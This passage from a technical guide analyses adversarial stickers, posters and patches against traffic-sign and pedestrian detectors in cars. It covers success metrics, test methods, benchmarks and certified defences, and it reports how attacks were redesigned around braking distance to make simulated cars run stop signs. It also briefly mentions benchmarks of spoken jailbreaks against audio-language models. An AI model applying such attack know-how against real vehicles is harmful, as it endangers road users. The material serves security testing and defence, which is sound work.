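RP2's average success rate over the six distances is 56.8%. At 35 mph, a car travels 15.6 metres per second and covers the last 30 metres in just under two seconds. If it needs 1 second to memorise a sign, it gets two chances. The detector misses the sign in about 86% of frames during the first and 25% during the second (assuming the rate at 4 to 5 metres holds for the last 5 metres). SysHA is then 0.86 × 0.25, or about 20%. If 0.5 seconds are enough, the car gets four chances, with miss rates of about 100%, 72%, 18% and 34%, and SysHA drops to about 4%. The same recordings can therefore give a success rate of 57%, 20% or 4%, depending on the metric and the assumed memorisation time.

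YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign, the control, in 49.6% of frames on average, because it could not detect stop signs beyond 20 metres. The pattern raised that average by only 7 percentage points. By the same calculation as above, the unaltered sign would stay off the display in about 8% of drives if memorising took 1 second and in none if it took 0.5 seconds.

Speed matters too, since a slow car has more time to detect the sign. At 5 mph, the last 30 metres take more than 13 seconds. With RP2's rates and a memorising time of 1 second, SysHA falls well below 1%. The tests on the four cars were run at this speed, so stickers that failed in them might work more often on a car that memorises signs and passes at 35 mph. Slow tests are safer to run, but they can make a car look more resistant to hiding attacks than it is.

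Wang and colleagues applied their measures to published white-box attacks that succeeded in about 50% to 90% of frames. Some of these attacks succeeded in 6.6% of drives or fewer.

The formulas treat successes as independent, but they seldom are. A pattern that works at 12 metres in the evening sun will probably also work at 8 metres. When successes cluster, the true rate for hiding is higher than SysHA and the true rate for appearing is lower than SysAA. The measures are still closer than a frame average to what a driver would see, but testers should use them to plan test drives, not as a substitute for driving.

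### Memory is not the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memorisation may be a major reason the attacks failed on production cars, but their results show that it can't be the only one. Car C1 resisted every attack even though it does not memorise signs, which should have made it easier to fool. The only car the attacks fooled was C2, which does memorise signs.

The results for C2 imply very strong attacks, because the two successful patterns must have kept the sign hidden throughout a slow approach with many chances to detect it, three times in a row. For C1, the simplest explanation is that the patterns did not transfer. C1's manufacturer presumably uses a different model, training images and camera from those of the research systems, and transfer rates vary widely even between research models.

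A carmaker can find out which explanation applies to its car by recording the detector's output as well as the display. If the detector finds the altered sign in most frames, the pattern did not transfer. If it misses the sign in most frames and the display still shows it, the car's memory made up for a weak detector. A car with the second result is more vulnerable, because a slightly better pattern, or a bend that shortens the approach, could remove the few detections it depends on.

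### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues calculated the success of appearing attacks from recordings and did not run them on the four cars. Ma and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing the DiffSign posters on two production cars from leading brands, again unnamed. Because one car did not recognise stop signs, the posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign for one car and a "children crossing" sign for the other.

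The team drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or to the side. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays. After every pass, the team moved the car away from the site and checked that its memory was clear. Otherwise, a false sign left over from one pass could have counted as a success in the next.

The resulting success rate of 97% per pass is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as the theory of spatial memorization would predict. But the two studies differ in cars, signs and method of attack, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap is due to memory. DiffSign also transferred well between research models, where memory is not a factor.

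The team also claims that the false stop sign, which failed in more than half of the frames at night, would succeed in 100% of drives by a car that memorises signs. The team inferred this from how such memory works, not from a drive at night.

A car may display a false sign without reacting to it, so Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign would make a car stop. The DiffSign poster stopped the simulated car in all ten runs, while the older SIB poster stopped it in none. The car recognised the DiffSign poster from far away but the SIB poster only at short range, too late to affect its decision. So although one detection at any point may be enough to put a false sign on the display, SysAA overstates the danger if that detection comes when the car has almost passed the poster.

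*Dynamic Deception* reports a similar gap for pedestrians who carry patterns that a car mistakes for a stop sign. In several tests, the model frequently detected a stop sign instead of the pedestrians, but the vehicle did not stop, and the researchers do not know why.

### Does a simulated car run the stop sign?

For hiding attacks, the best evidence on driving errors comes from the 2023 study that supplied the RP2 recordings. Wang and colleagues noticed that researchers in earlier papers had counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign but had never checked whether a car would run it.

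The researchers printed signs for five combinations of attack and detector and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. For each 5-metre stretch, they measured how often the detector missed the sign, using at least 400 frames. Then they drove a simulated car through a virtual San Francisco. The simulator supplied correct detections, and the software randomly deleted some of them at the miss rate measured for that distance. A tracker, a planner and a controller processed the remaining detections, and the car's movements determined its next view of the sign.

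| Attack | Detector | Frames without a detection | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The researchers repeated each test ten times at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph) and excluded speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs. The attacks caused no violations.

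The tracker explains part of this. In one common setting, it starts to track a sign after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability that it misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. Short-term tracking is enough to defeat an attack that works in only a tenth of frames, even though this tracker has no long-term memory for places.

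The random deletion may have made the simulated car too safe, though. On a real road, misses tend to cluster, for instance while the sun is behind the sign, which makes a cluster of six much more likely than calculated.

### Braking distance decides which frames matter

A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from speed v needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. The study used two rates, 3.4 m/s² for gentle braking and 6.0 m/s² for hard braking:

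| Speed | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 36 m | 20 m |

Misses don't count when the car is closer to the stop line than its braking distance, because it can't stop in time anyway. Misses at very long range don't count either, because the detector would not have found an unaltered sign at that distance.

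The designers of the older attacks had not taken this into account, and optimised their patterns for a wide range of sign sizes in the image with equal weight on each. In a real approach, the sign is small most of the time. With the camera from the earlier examples, a stop sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels while the car drives 15 metres, and from 50 to 100 pixels in the next 7.5. Each pixel of growth therefore takes four times as long in the first stretch as in the second. In general, the share of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s².

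Wang's group redesigned the attacks by weighting the sizes in this way and by limiting them to the distances that matter for braking. For FTE on YOLO v5, the change had this effect on the share of missed frames:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
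| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average over the whole approach rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but the simulated car now ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph, where the car can wait until it is 10 metres away to brake hard, the redesigned pattern failed in every run, and a further variant worked in 10%. The redesigned FTE on YOLO v3 caused violations in 40% of runs at 25 mph and in all runs at 30 mph. The redesigned RP2 caused violations in all runs at 25 mph.

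The finding that earlier attacks caused no violations applies to patterns designed without regard to braking, so it is not evidence that hiding attacks are harmless. The group needed only two changes to produce attacks that did cause violations. However, all the redesigned attacks were white-box, and the group has not shown that they transfer to a production car.

The finding also depends on how hard the car may brake, and the main tests allowed hard braking. When the group limited braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, even the original FTE pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The group gives no figure for the unaltered sign under the same limit. Since YOLO v5 found that sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres, some of these violations might have happened without any attack. A real car would also not be bound by this limit. If it detects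 the sign at 30 metres, it can still stop by braking at 4.1 m/s², which is uncomfortable but well within its ability.

In these simulations, attacks on pedestrian detection succeeded more often than attacks on stop-sign detection. The group also tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from visible-light detectors. Across three detectors and three speeds, the original pattern led to collisions in an average of 47% of runs, and the redesigned pattern in 82%. These rates come from patterns inserted digitally into real videos, not from printed shirts. Still, they contradict the idea that the rest of the driving system will always correct a fooled detector.

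### What is missing in 2026

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of altered signs on a driverless car in commercial service. The DiffSign drives from November 2025 seem to be the latest such tests on production cars. The Perspective-Shift team used a self-driving research vehicle in 2026, but it altered the sensors rather than the signs.

Researchers are aware of the gap. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 simulations as a reason to test attacks on real hardware, where the car's reactions change what its camera records. It also cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane centring leave the lane before a driver could react. That error fed directly into the steering, so its effect did not depend on whether the car retained an earlier sign detection or missed a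 stop line.

The largest unknown is how these attacks affect robotaxis. A robotaxi whose map includes signs may be immune to a sticker on a known stop sign but not to an attack involving a temporary sign that the map lacks. Outsiders riding in the car can't tell whether it stopped because of its cameras or its map, so a useful test needs the company's data.

### How to test the whole car

The first step is to measure the car's memory with an unaltered sign. The tester shows the sign for a set time, hides it and checks whether the car still displays it. Repeating this with shorter and shorter times gives t, which SysHA and SysAA depend on. The tester then drives past the hidden sign's position to learn when the car clears it from memory.

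A car's memory of signs can also spoil the comparison between an altered and an unaltered sign. If the control drive comes first and the sign is still stored, a hiding attack at the same spot will seem to fail. The tester should clear the memory before each pass, as Ma's team did, and confirm that it is clear by approaching the spot with no sign there.

Each pass should cover the full braking distance at the speed of the road, on a closed track and with a driver ready to take over. For each one, the tester should record four things:

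- the distances at which the detector found the sign, if the carmaker gives access to this output
- what the display showed, and when
- when the car began to brake or change speed, and how strongly
- where it stopped in relation to the line

When a car only displays signs, only its driver can fail the last two measurements. If drivers rely on the display, a missing or false limit may change how fast they drive, but none of the studies above measured this.

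Testers should choose the number of passes based on the claim they want to make. Three passes per combination are enough to find a weakness as large as C2's. Showing that an attack succeeds in less than 10% of passes requires the 29 straight failures mentioned earlier, and the result holds only for that combination of car, sign, pattern and speed.

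## Choosing a benchmark and reading its score

Test drives are slow and expensive, so most published attack success rates come from stored images or recordings. An ordinary dataset contains unaltered signs, people or speech, and is used to measure how well a model recognises them. Researchers often add their own attacks in different ways, so two success rates on the same dataset may not be comparable. An attack benchmark supplies the attacks as well as the data, or sets rules for applying and scoring them.

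### GTSRB, LISA and ARTS contain no attacks

Most sign studies start from one of three ordinary datasets: the German *GTSRB dataset*, the American *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* or ARTS. Official pages describe the first two. *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (Wilson, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) presents the second version of ARTS, which uses road images from Vermont.

| Dataset | Size | Images |
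|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | More than 50,000 images, 43 types of sign | One cropped sign each, 15 to 250 pixels across |
| LISA | 7,855 labelled signs in 6,610 frames, 47 types | Whole frames, some in black and white |
| ARTS, version 2 | 47,589 labelled signs in 25,544 images, 199 types | Whole frames of 1920 × 1080 pixels |

GTSRB can't measure a hiding attack, because somebody has already found and cropped each sign. Its training images also come in sets of 30 that show the same physical sign, so 3,000 images show only 100 signs. If a researcher splits a set between training and testing, the model is tested on signs it was trained on.

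LISA and ARTS contain whole frames, so both can be used to test detectors, but a colour pattern loses its colour in LISA's black and white frames. ARTS gives each physical sign a number, so a tester can group all the images of one sign. Its images are about 8 metres apart, so only about four cover the last 30 metres before a sign. Four images are enough to check whether a detector ever finds the sign. Wilson and colleagues also used the images to test a tracker they had designed for such wide gaps, but a tracker designed for many frames a second needs continuous video.

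A high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a classifier can resist attacks. RP2 fooled two classifiers that were more than 90% accurate on ordinary signs from LISA and GTSRB.

Newer datasets are larger but still not designed to test attacks. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) presents 100,000 street images from around the world, with more than 300 types of sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) merges many collections into TS-1M, which has 454 types of sign and about 1.27 million images, including artificially altered copies. The paper tests models on unfamiliar regions, rare signs, unclear images and recognition with written descriptions, but none of these tests involves a deliberate attack. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did well on unfamiliar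 regions and rare signs.

### APRICOT: photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, taken by 20 volunteers with phones in public places, in varied light and from varied distances and angles. The patches are appearing attacks, designed to make a detector report one of ten everyday objects, such as a person, a bottle or a suitcase, and none imitates a traffic sign.

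Braunegg and colleagues designed the patches on three detectors and counted the share of patches that produced at least one false detection. This table gives the white-box results:

| Detector | Intended object, patch added digitally | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, patch added digitally | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
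| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patches seem to lose most of their effect when printed and photographed, but the photographed patches also covered less of the image, typically about 2% compared with 5% to 25% for the digital ones. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the intended object appeared in 15% of photographs and 7% of digital images, so size may explain much of the drop for this detector.

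Even 2% of the image is a large share for a patch seen by a car's camera. The patches were about 25 centimetres across. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples and a 1920 × 1080 image, a patch that size fills 2% of the image at about 1.2 metres and 0.03% at 10 metres.

Another weakness of the figures for "any false object" is that Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph harmless patches for comparison. Square patches often produced the label "kite" and round ones "doughnut", so a colourful square with no optimised pattern might have produced "kite" too. It is therefore unclear how much of the 43% is due to the attack.

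APRICOT remains useful for testing software that finds patches in real photographs. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added the exact outline of every patch, so testers can check whether a defence removes the whole patch and nothing else.

### REAP: patches rendered onto real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took a middle course between photographing printed patches and pasting digital ones onto simple pictures. They prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs so that software can add any patch to them realistically. For each sign, the software finds four reference points on the outline and uses them to tilt and stretch the patch to match. (A triangle has only three corners, so the match is less exact.) Then it adjusts the brightness with the formula

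P′ = αP + β

where P is a pixel value in the patch and P′ is its value in the photograph. The software sets β to the value that a fifth of the sign's pixels fall below, and α to the difference between that value and the one that a fifth of them exceed. If the two values are 0.1 and 0.5 on a sign in the shade, β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. White in the patch (1) becomes 0.5 and black (0) becomes 0.1, so the patch looks as shaded as the sign.

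To check the rendering, the team photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and compared the real patches with rendered ones. This rendering method gave the smallest error in position and one of the smallest in brightness. The check did not measure how often each version fooled a detector.

The team then computed white-box patches, one for each type of sign, and compared REAP with a simpler simulation. The simpler one pasted a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds and rotated it by up to 15°, without matching the lighting. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch. The small patch measured 25 × 25 centimetres, and the large one was two pieces of 25 × 51 centimetres.

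| Detector | Small patch, simple simulation | Small patch, REAP | Large patch, simple simulation | Large patch, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple simulation overstated the attack's effectiveness every time. A fixed correction would not solve this, because the signs that were easiest to attack in the simple simulation were often not the easiest in REAP. Much of the difference came from lighting. Without the brightness adjustment, the success rate in REAP rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

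Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people believed. Their results support this for small patches but not for large ones, which succeeded on more than 80% of signs. Earlier physical attacks on detectors used patches about as big as the large ones, so REAP does not contradict their high success rates. People would notice a patch that size but, as with graffiti, might not remove it.

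The score also depends on which version of REAP a study used. The results in the table come from REAP-S, which was called REAP until August 2023 and sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The current REAP has the 100 most common types of sign. With the small patch, Faster R-CNN missed 50.5% of signs in REAP-S and 15.4% in the current REAP. The team had expected REAP-S to be easier for the defender. One possible reason for the opposite result is that the attacker had 50 images per group to design a patch in REAP-S, but only 5 per type in the current REAP.

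### Three success rates from the same detections

Suppose a tester films four drives past a stop sign, takes ten frames from each and makes a copy of every frame with a patch added to the sign. The detector runs on both the originals and the patched copies. If it misses the sign in an original frame, it also misses the sign in the patched copy.

| Drive | Frames | Sign found without the patch | Sign found with the patch |
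|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The tester can now report three success rates for this hiding attack:

- **All frames:** the detector misses the patched sign in 28 of 40 frames, or 70%.
- **Frames detected before the attack:** the patch hides the sign in 18 of the 30 frames where the detector had found it, or 60%.
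- **Drives past the sign:** the detector never finds the sign in 1 of 4 drives, or 25%.

All three rates are correct, but the first includes ten misses that the patch did not cause. The second rate excludes them and is the best measure of the patch's effect on the detector. It requires matching frames, which are automatically available when the patch is added digitally. On a test track, no two drives produce identical frames, so the tester has to compare the altered and unaltered signs at the same distances. The third rate is closest to what matters for a car that remembers signs, but four drives are far too few to estimate it well.

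REAP's results show the same effect. In the test with the small patch, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of the unaltered signs and 50.5% of the patched ones. An article could report that the attack "hid half of the signs", that it raised the miss rate by 30 percentage points, or that it had a success rate of 39.2%, which counts only signs that the detector found without the patch. Dividing the 30.3-point increase by the 79.8% of signs found without the patch gives about 38%, and the small difference from 39.2% can arise because the published rates are averages over the groups of signs. REAP can't provide a rate per drive, because its photographs don't follow a car's approach to a sign.

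Measuring success per drive instead of per frame can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Wang and colleagues tested the hiding and appearing versions of SIB on the model it was designed for. The hiding attack had the higher success rate per frame, but when they estimated success per drive with SysHA and SysAA, hiding succeeded in 45.1% of drives and appearing in 87.6%.

### Simulators that test the model and simulators that test the car

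A simulator lets a tester repeat the same approach to a sign and change only the adversarial pattern. Several benchmarks use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, but they do not necessarily measure driving.

CARLA-GeAR, which Nesti and colleagues released in 2022, generates images of simulated streets with patches on billboards or the back of a truck. It scores the output of vision models, such as detected objects or estimated distances, without simulating how a car would react to errors. PADetBench, which Lian and colleagues released in 2024, also uses simulated images, although its name refers to physical attacks. It compares 20 attacks on 48 detectors under controlled distances, angles and weather.

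PASS, by Shen and colleagues (2022), tests the whole vehicle by connecting a simulated world to driving software, so a missed sign can affect the tracker, the planner and the brakes. The score can be the share of runs in which the car fails to stop. PADetBench is better for finding out which detectors are vulnerable to a pattern, and PASS is better for finding out whether that vulnerability affects how the car behaves as it approaches a junction.

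Hingun and colleagues say that simulators offer the most precise control, but that varied scenes take a lot of work to build and look less realistic than photographs. A tester can check how much the lack of realism matters by printing one pattern, filming it on a track and comparing the detector's miss rate at each distance with the rate in simulation. If the rates differ widely, the simulated driving results are unreliable too.

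Researchers have not agreed on a standard. In their 2026 survey, Gupta and Passerone propose a common set of datasets, measures and test procedures for vision systems in cars as a direction for future research.

### Thermal images: ordinary datasets only

Three public datasets dominate research on thermal pedestrian detection:

| Dataset | Contents | View |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR ADAS | About 26,000 labelled thermal and visible frames in the later version | From a car |
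| KAIST | About 95,000 matched pairs of thermal and visible images, by day and night | From a car |
| LLVIP | About 15,500 matched pairs, mostly in the dark | From above, like a surveillance camera |

KAIST is suitable for testing in-vehicle pedestrian detectors that combine visible and thermal images, because it contains matched pairs of these images taken from a car. None of the three datasets includes adversarial attacks.

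As of October 2026, there appears to be no shared benchmark for physical attacks on thermal pedestrian detection. The studies of the cold patches, the heated panel and the insulated coat each used their own test images, volunteers and distances, so their success rates cannot be used to rank the attacks.

A thermal version of REAP would be harder to build because its software would have to predict how warm a patch looks, which depends on its emissivity, the air temperature and how long someone has worn it. Brightness values copied from a thermal image of a coat at 5 °C would be wrong at 25 °C. Until such a benchmark exists, testers can at least publish their thermal recordings with the temperatures, so others can run new detectors on them.

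### Speech: word errors are not false commands

For speech recognisers, the closest equivalent is Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues released in 2024. It applies more than a hundred kinds of disturbance to recorded speech, including noise, echo and changes in speed, as well as some adversarial attacks. Its main measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

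Word error rate does not measure how often an attack triggers a command. If a passenger says "open the window" and the recogniser outputs "open a window", one word in three is wrong, but the car still does the right thing. If it outputs "close the window", the word error rate is also 33%, but the car does the opposite. An attack that turns speech into nonsense can reach 100% without triggering any command.

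Newer benchmarks test audio-language models. JALMBench and AudioTrust, both from 2025, include tests of whether spoken attacks make these models break their safety rules. These tests mainly cover jailbreaks by the user, not commands hidden in a song or voice message. No public benchmark appears to play attacks through loudspeakers in a moving car and count how many commands the system carries out.

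### A checklist for published results

The six items below apply to any claim that a system is vulnerable or safe. The last two columns show how far the main published tests with APRICOT and REAP meet them.

| Item | What the report should give | APRICOT | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean performance | The score on the same scenes without the pattern | No, ordinary images come from another dataset | Yes |
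| Harmless-pattern control | The score with a plain or random pattern of the same size | No | No |
| Unseen models | Results on models not used to design the pattern | Yes, two other detectors for each patch | Partly, for defended detectors |
| Distances | A separate result for each distance | Partly, grouped by how much of the image the patch fills | Partly, distances vary but the main results are averages |
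| Repeated trials | Several drives or recordings per pattern | Yes, 10 to 42 photographs of each patch | Partly, many signs but no repeated drives |
| Adaptive attacks | A pattern redesigned against the defence | No, the patches are fixed | Yes, testers can compute new patches |

GTSRB, LISA, ARTS and the three thermal datasets provide only the first item, so the researcher has to add the rest. Of the other benchmarks, PADetBench covers unseen models and distances, and PASS allows repeated drives. Speech Robust Bench measures clean performance but doesn't account for the distance from a loudspeaker to a car's microphone.

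REAP lacks a random-patch control, but a tester can easily add one by rendering a patch of random colours, with the same size and position, onto the same signs and counting the misses again. If the random patch makes the detector miss 25% of the signs and the optimised patch 39%, covering part of the sign accounts for most of the effect, and a muddy sign could be nearly as dangerous as an attacked one.

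## Testing defences

A defence can stop every attack in a benchmark and still fail on the road, because an attacker can buy the car, study the defence and redesign the attack to get past it. Testers therefore need to try these adaptive attacks before trusting a high score. They also need to measure how much the defence worsens performance on ordinary inputs, since a car meets far more clean signs than altered ones.

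### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training uses attacked inputs as training examples. At each step, the software computes a harmful change for the current model, adds it to an image and trains the model to output the correct label anyway. In the notation of the first section, it searches for the weights θ that

minimise the average over all images of: max J(x + η, y), subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

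In adversarial training, an attack alters the inputs to maximise the network's loss, and ordinary training then adjusts the network to minimise that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method as the attack. On handwritten digits, the network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

A stronger search can defeat this defence. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on one-step examples of small colour photographs. It correctly classified 95.1% of new one-step examples, but none of those found by a many-step search within the same limit ε. When the team trained on many-step examples instead, accuracy against the many-step attack rose to 45.8%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after normal training.

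These experiments limited the change to each pixel. A sticker can change a small area by any amount, so training against stickers needs examples with patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues built a set of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). Retraining existing patch defences on these images improved average precision by a mean of 15.09%. They also found that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against mainly because they differ from the training data, so an attacker may succeed with a new style of pattern.

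### Finding the patch and removing it

Many defences search the image for the patch, blank it out or smooth it, and pass the cleaned image to the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine of them on pedestrian detection in visible light, using 11 detectors and 13 kinds of attack. Without a defence, average precision under attack was 0.31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 0.77 on average and 0.56 in its worst case, and took 71 milliseconds per image. Another, PAD, reached 0.76 but took about 30 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time.

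The attacker in this comparison knew the detector but had not designed the patches to evade the defence. In separate tests, adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass" existing defences, so the 0.77 does not apply to an attacker who has studied NutNet.

The benchmark also gives testers a reason to score the final detections, because NAPGuard located patches most accurately but NutNet protected the detector better. Some defences removed harmless background, and the same mistake on a traffic sign could remove the speed limit from the image.

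In a physical test with printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of straight ahead, which is usually the view from a car approaching a sign.

### How masking an image produces a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no attack of a stated kind can change the output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) showed how to get such a proof for any image classifier by covering parts of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels, and still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label classifiers.

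The method starts with an assumed maximum patch size. For traffic signs, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, assumed a 5 × 5 pixel patch on a 32 × 32 pixel image. They used 36 square masks, each 9 pixels wide, in a grid of six by six. Neighbouring masks start 5 pixels apart, so the first in a row covers pixels 1 to 9 and the second covers pixels 6 to 14. A patch that starts at pixel 5 fits under the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 6 fits under the second. In general, some mask always covers the whole patch if

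m = p + s − 1

where m is the width of the mask, p the width of the patch and s the distance between the starts of neighbouring masks.

The defence then works in three steps:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the resulting labels match the minority label, it outputs that label.
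3. If no minority label passes this check, it outputs the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier read a 50 km/h sign as 100. One mask covers the whole patch, and the classifier outputs "50". The other 35 masks leave some of the patch exposed, and the classifier outputs "100". In the second step, the software adds each mask in turn to the image labelled "50". The patch stays covered, so all the labels are "50" and the defence outputs "50". A wrong minority label cannot pass this check. If a mask leaves part of the patch exposed and the classifier outputs "80", one of the added masks will cover the patch and change the label to "50", so the labels will not all agree.

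This reasoning holds only if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. Once a mask covers the patch, the attacked and clean images are identical, so a tester can check this without running an attack. With 36 masks, the tester tries 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. If the classifier gets all 666 right, no single patch of the assumed size can change the output, whatever its pattern or position. The share of test images that pass is the certified accuracy.

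On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 84.8% to 83.9%. Its main drawback was that it took about 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. A faster version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images.

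### Why the guarantee is weaker for traffic signs

Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German traffic sign images with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one. With the small network, it certified none of the 651 speed limit images. Masking the digits on a 30 sign can make it look like an 80 sign, whereas a dog with a masked ear still looks like a dog. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with a 50 km/h sign, which a classifier labelled as 50 under some masks and 100 under others.

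Saxena's team then trained the classifiers on images that already had two masks on them, often over the centre. The results for the larger network were:

| Measure | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean images, with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Images with a patch, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified images | 4.8% | 60.0% |

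Replacing an undefended, normally trained classifier with the defended one would raise the error rate on clean signs from 0.8% to 6.3%. The 85.7% accuracy was also measured using patches designed against the undefended classifier. Accuracy against the worst possible patch of that size lies between 60.0% and 85.7% on these images, and only an adaptive attack could narrow the range. The team used 2,000 test images, trained each network once and did not test printed stickers.

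The guarantee also excludes many of the attacks in earlier sections. On a 75-centimetre sign that fills the image, 5 pixels out of 32 correspond to about 12 centimetres, so even the smaller REAP patch, at 25 centimetres, is too large. Full-sign posters are also too large, as are lights or films that affect the whole image. Defending against two separate stickers requires a larger set of masks. When Xiang's team allowed for two 1% patches on 500 ImageNet images, the certified share was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one 2% patch.

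Finally, the certificate applies only to test images whose correct label is known. On the road, the software has no such label, so it can't determine whether the sign ahead belongs to the 60% or the other 40%. The classifier also needs a cropped image of the sign, so an attack that hides the sign from the detector would leave the classifier with nothing to classify.

### A guarantee for detectors

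*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to defend detectors against hiding attacks. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out a different side each time, which makes 120 masked images. Unless a patch is very large, some of these images leave it out but still show most of the object.

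The software keeps the boxes from the original image and adds any box from a masked image that doesn't largely overlap one of them. It then merges added boxes that cover the same object. An attacker's patch can hide an object from the detector in the original image, but it has no effect in a masked image that blanks it out. If the detector finds enough of the object in that image, the object appears in the final output.

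For one patch covering 1% of the image, ObjectSeeker with the detector YOLOR certified these shares of objects in a set of everyday photographs:

| Position of the patch | Certified objects |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% |
| Close to it | 46.7% |
| On it | 18.0% |

Without an attack, the detector found 80% of the objects, so it could have certified at most 80%. Average precision on clean images fell only from 0.943 to 0.929. But the bottom row is the relevant one for a sticker on a sign or a patterned shirt. By default, a detection counts if its box covers any part of the object. A box around a pedestrian's foot would count, though a planner might need the whole outline.

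The patch size needs converting before anyone applies these figures to a car. In a 1920 × 1080 image, a square 1% patch is 144 pixels wide. With the 1,000-pixel focal length from earlier examples, a stop sign appears that wide at about 5 metres. A carmaker should repeat the certification with patches scaled to the sign at each distance.

Running a detector 120 extra times is slow, although Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics processors and other optimisations could cut the delay to 40 milliseconds. The defence doesn't cover appearing attacks, which make the detector report a sign that isn't there. Such an attack may succeed by producing a false sign in only one masked image, because a box from any of them can enter the output.

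### Memory and maps

Keeping signs in memory involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, a car had five chances to detect a sign, and an attack worked at each with an independent probability of 50%. The carmaker can choose how many detections the car needs before it stores the sign:

| Detections needed | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
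| 2 | 18.8% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |

If a car stores a sign after one detection, it is hard to hide a real sign from it but easy to fool it with a false one. Requiring more detections reduces the second risk but increases the first, so the carmaker should choose the number according to the harm each error can do. For example, a car could store a stop sign after one detection but require several before it accepts a higher speed limit. An attacker could still hide the stop sign from further away or keep the false limit visible for longer, so the test should include both attacks.

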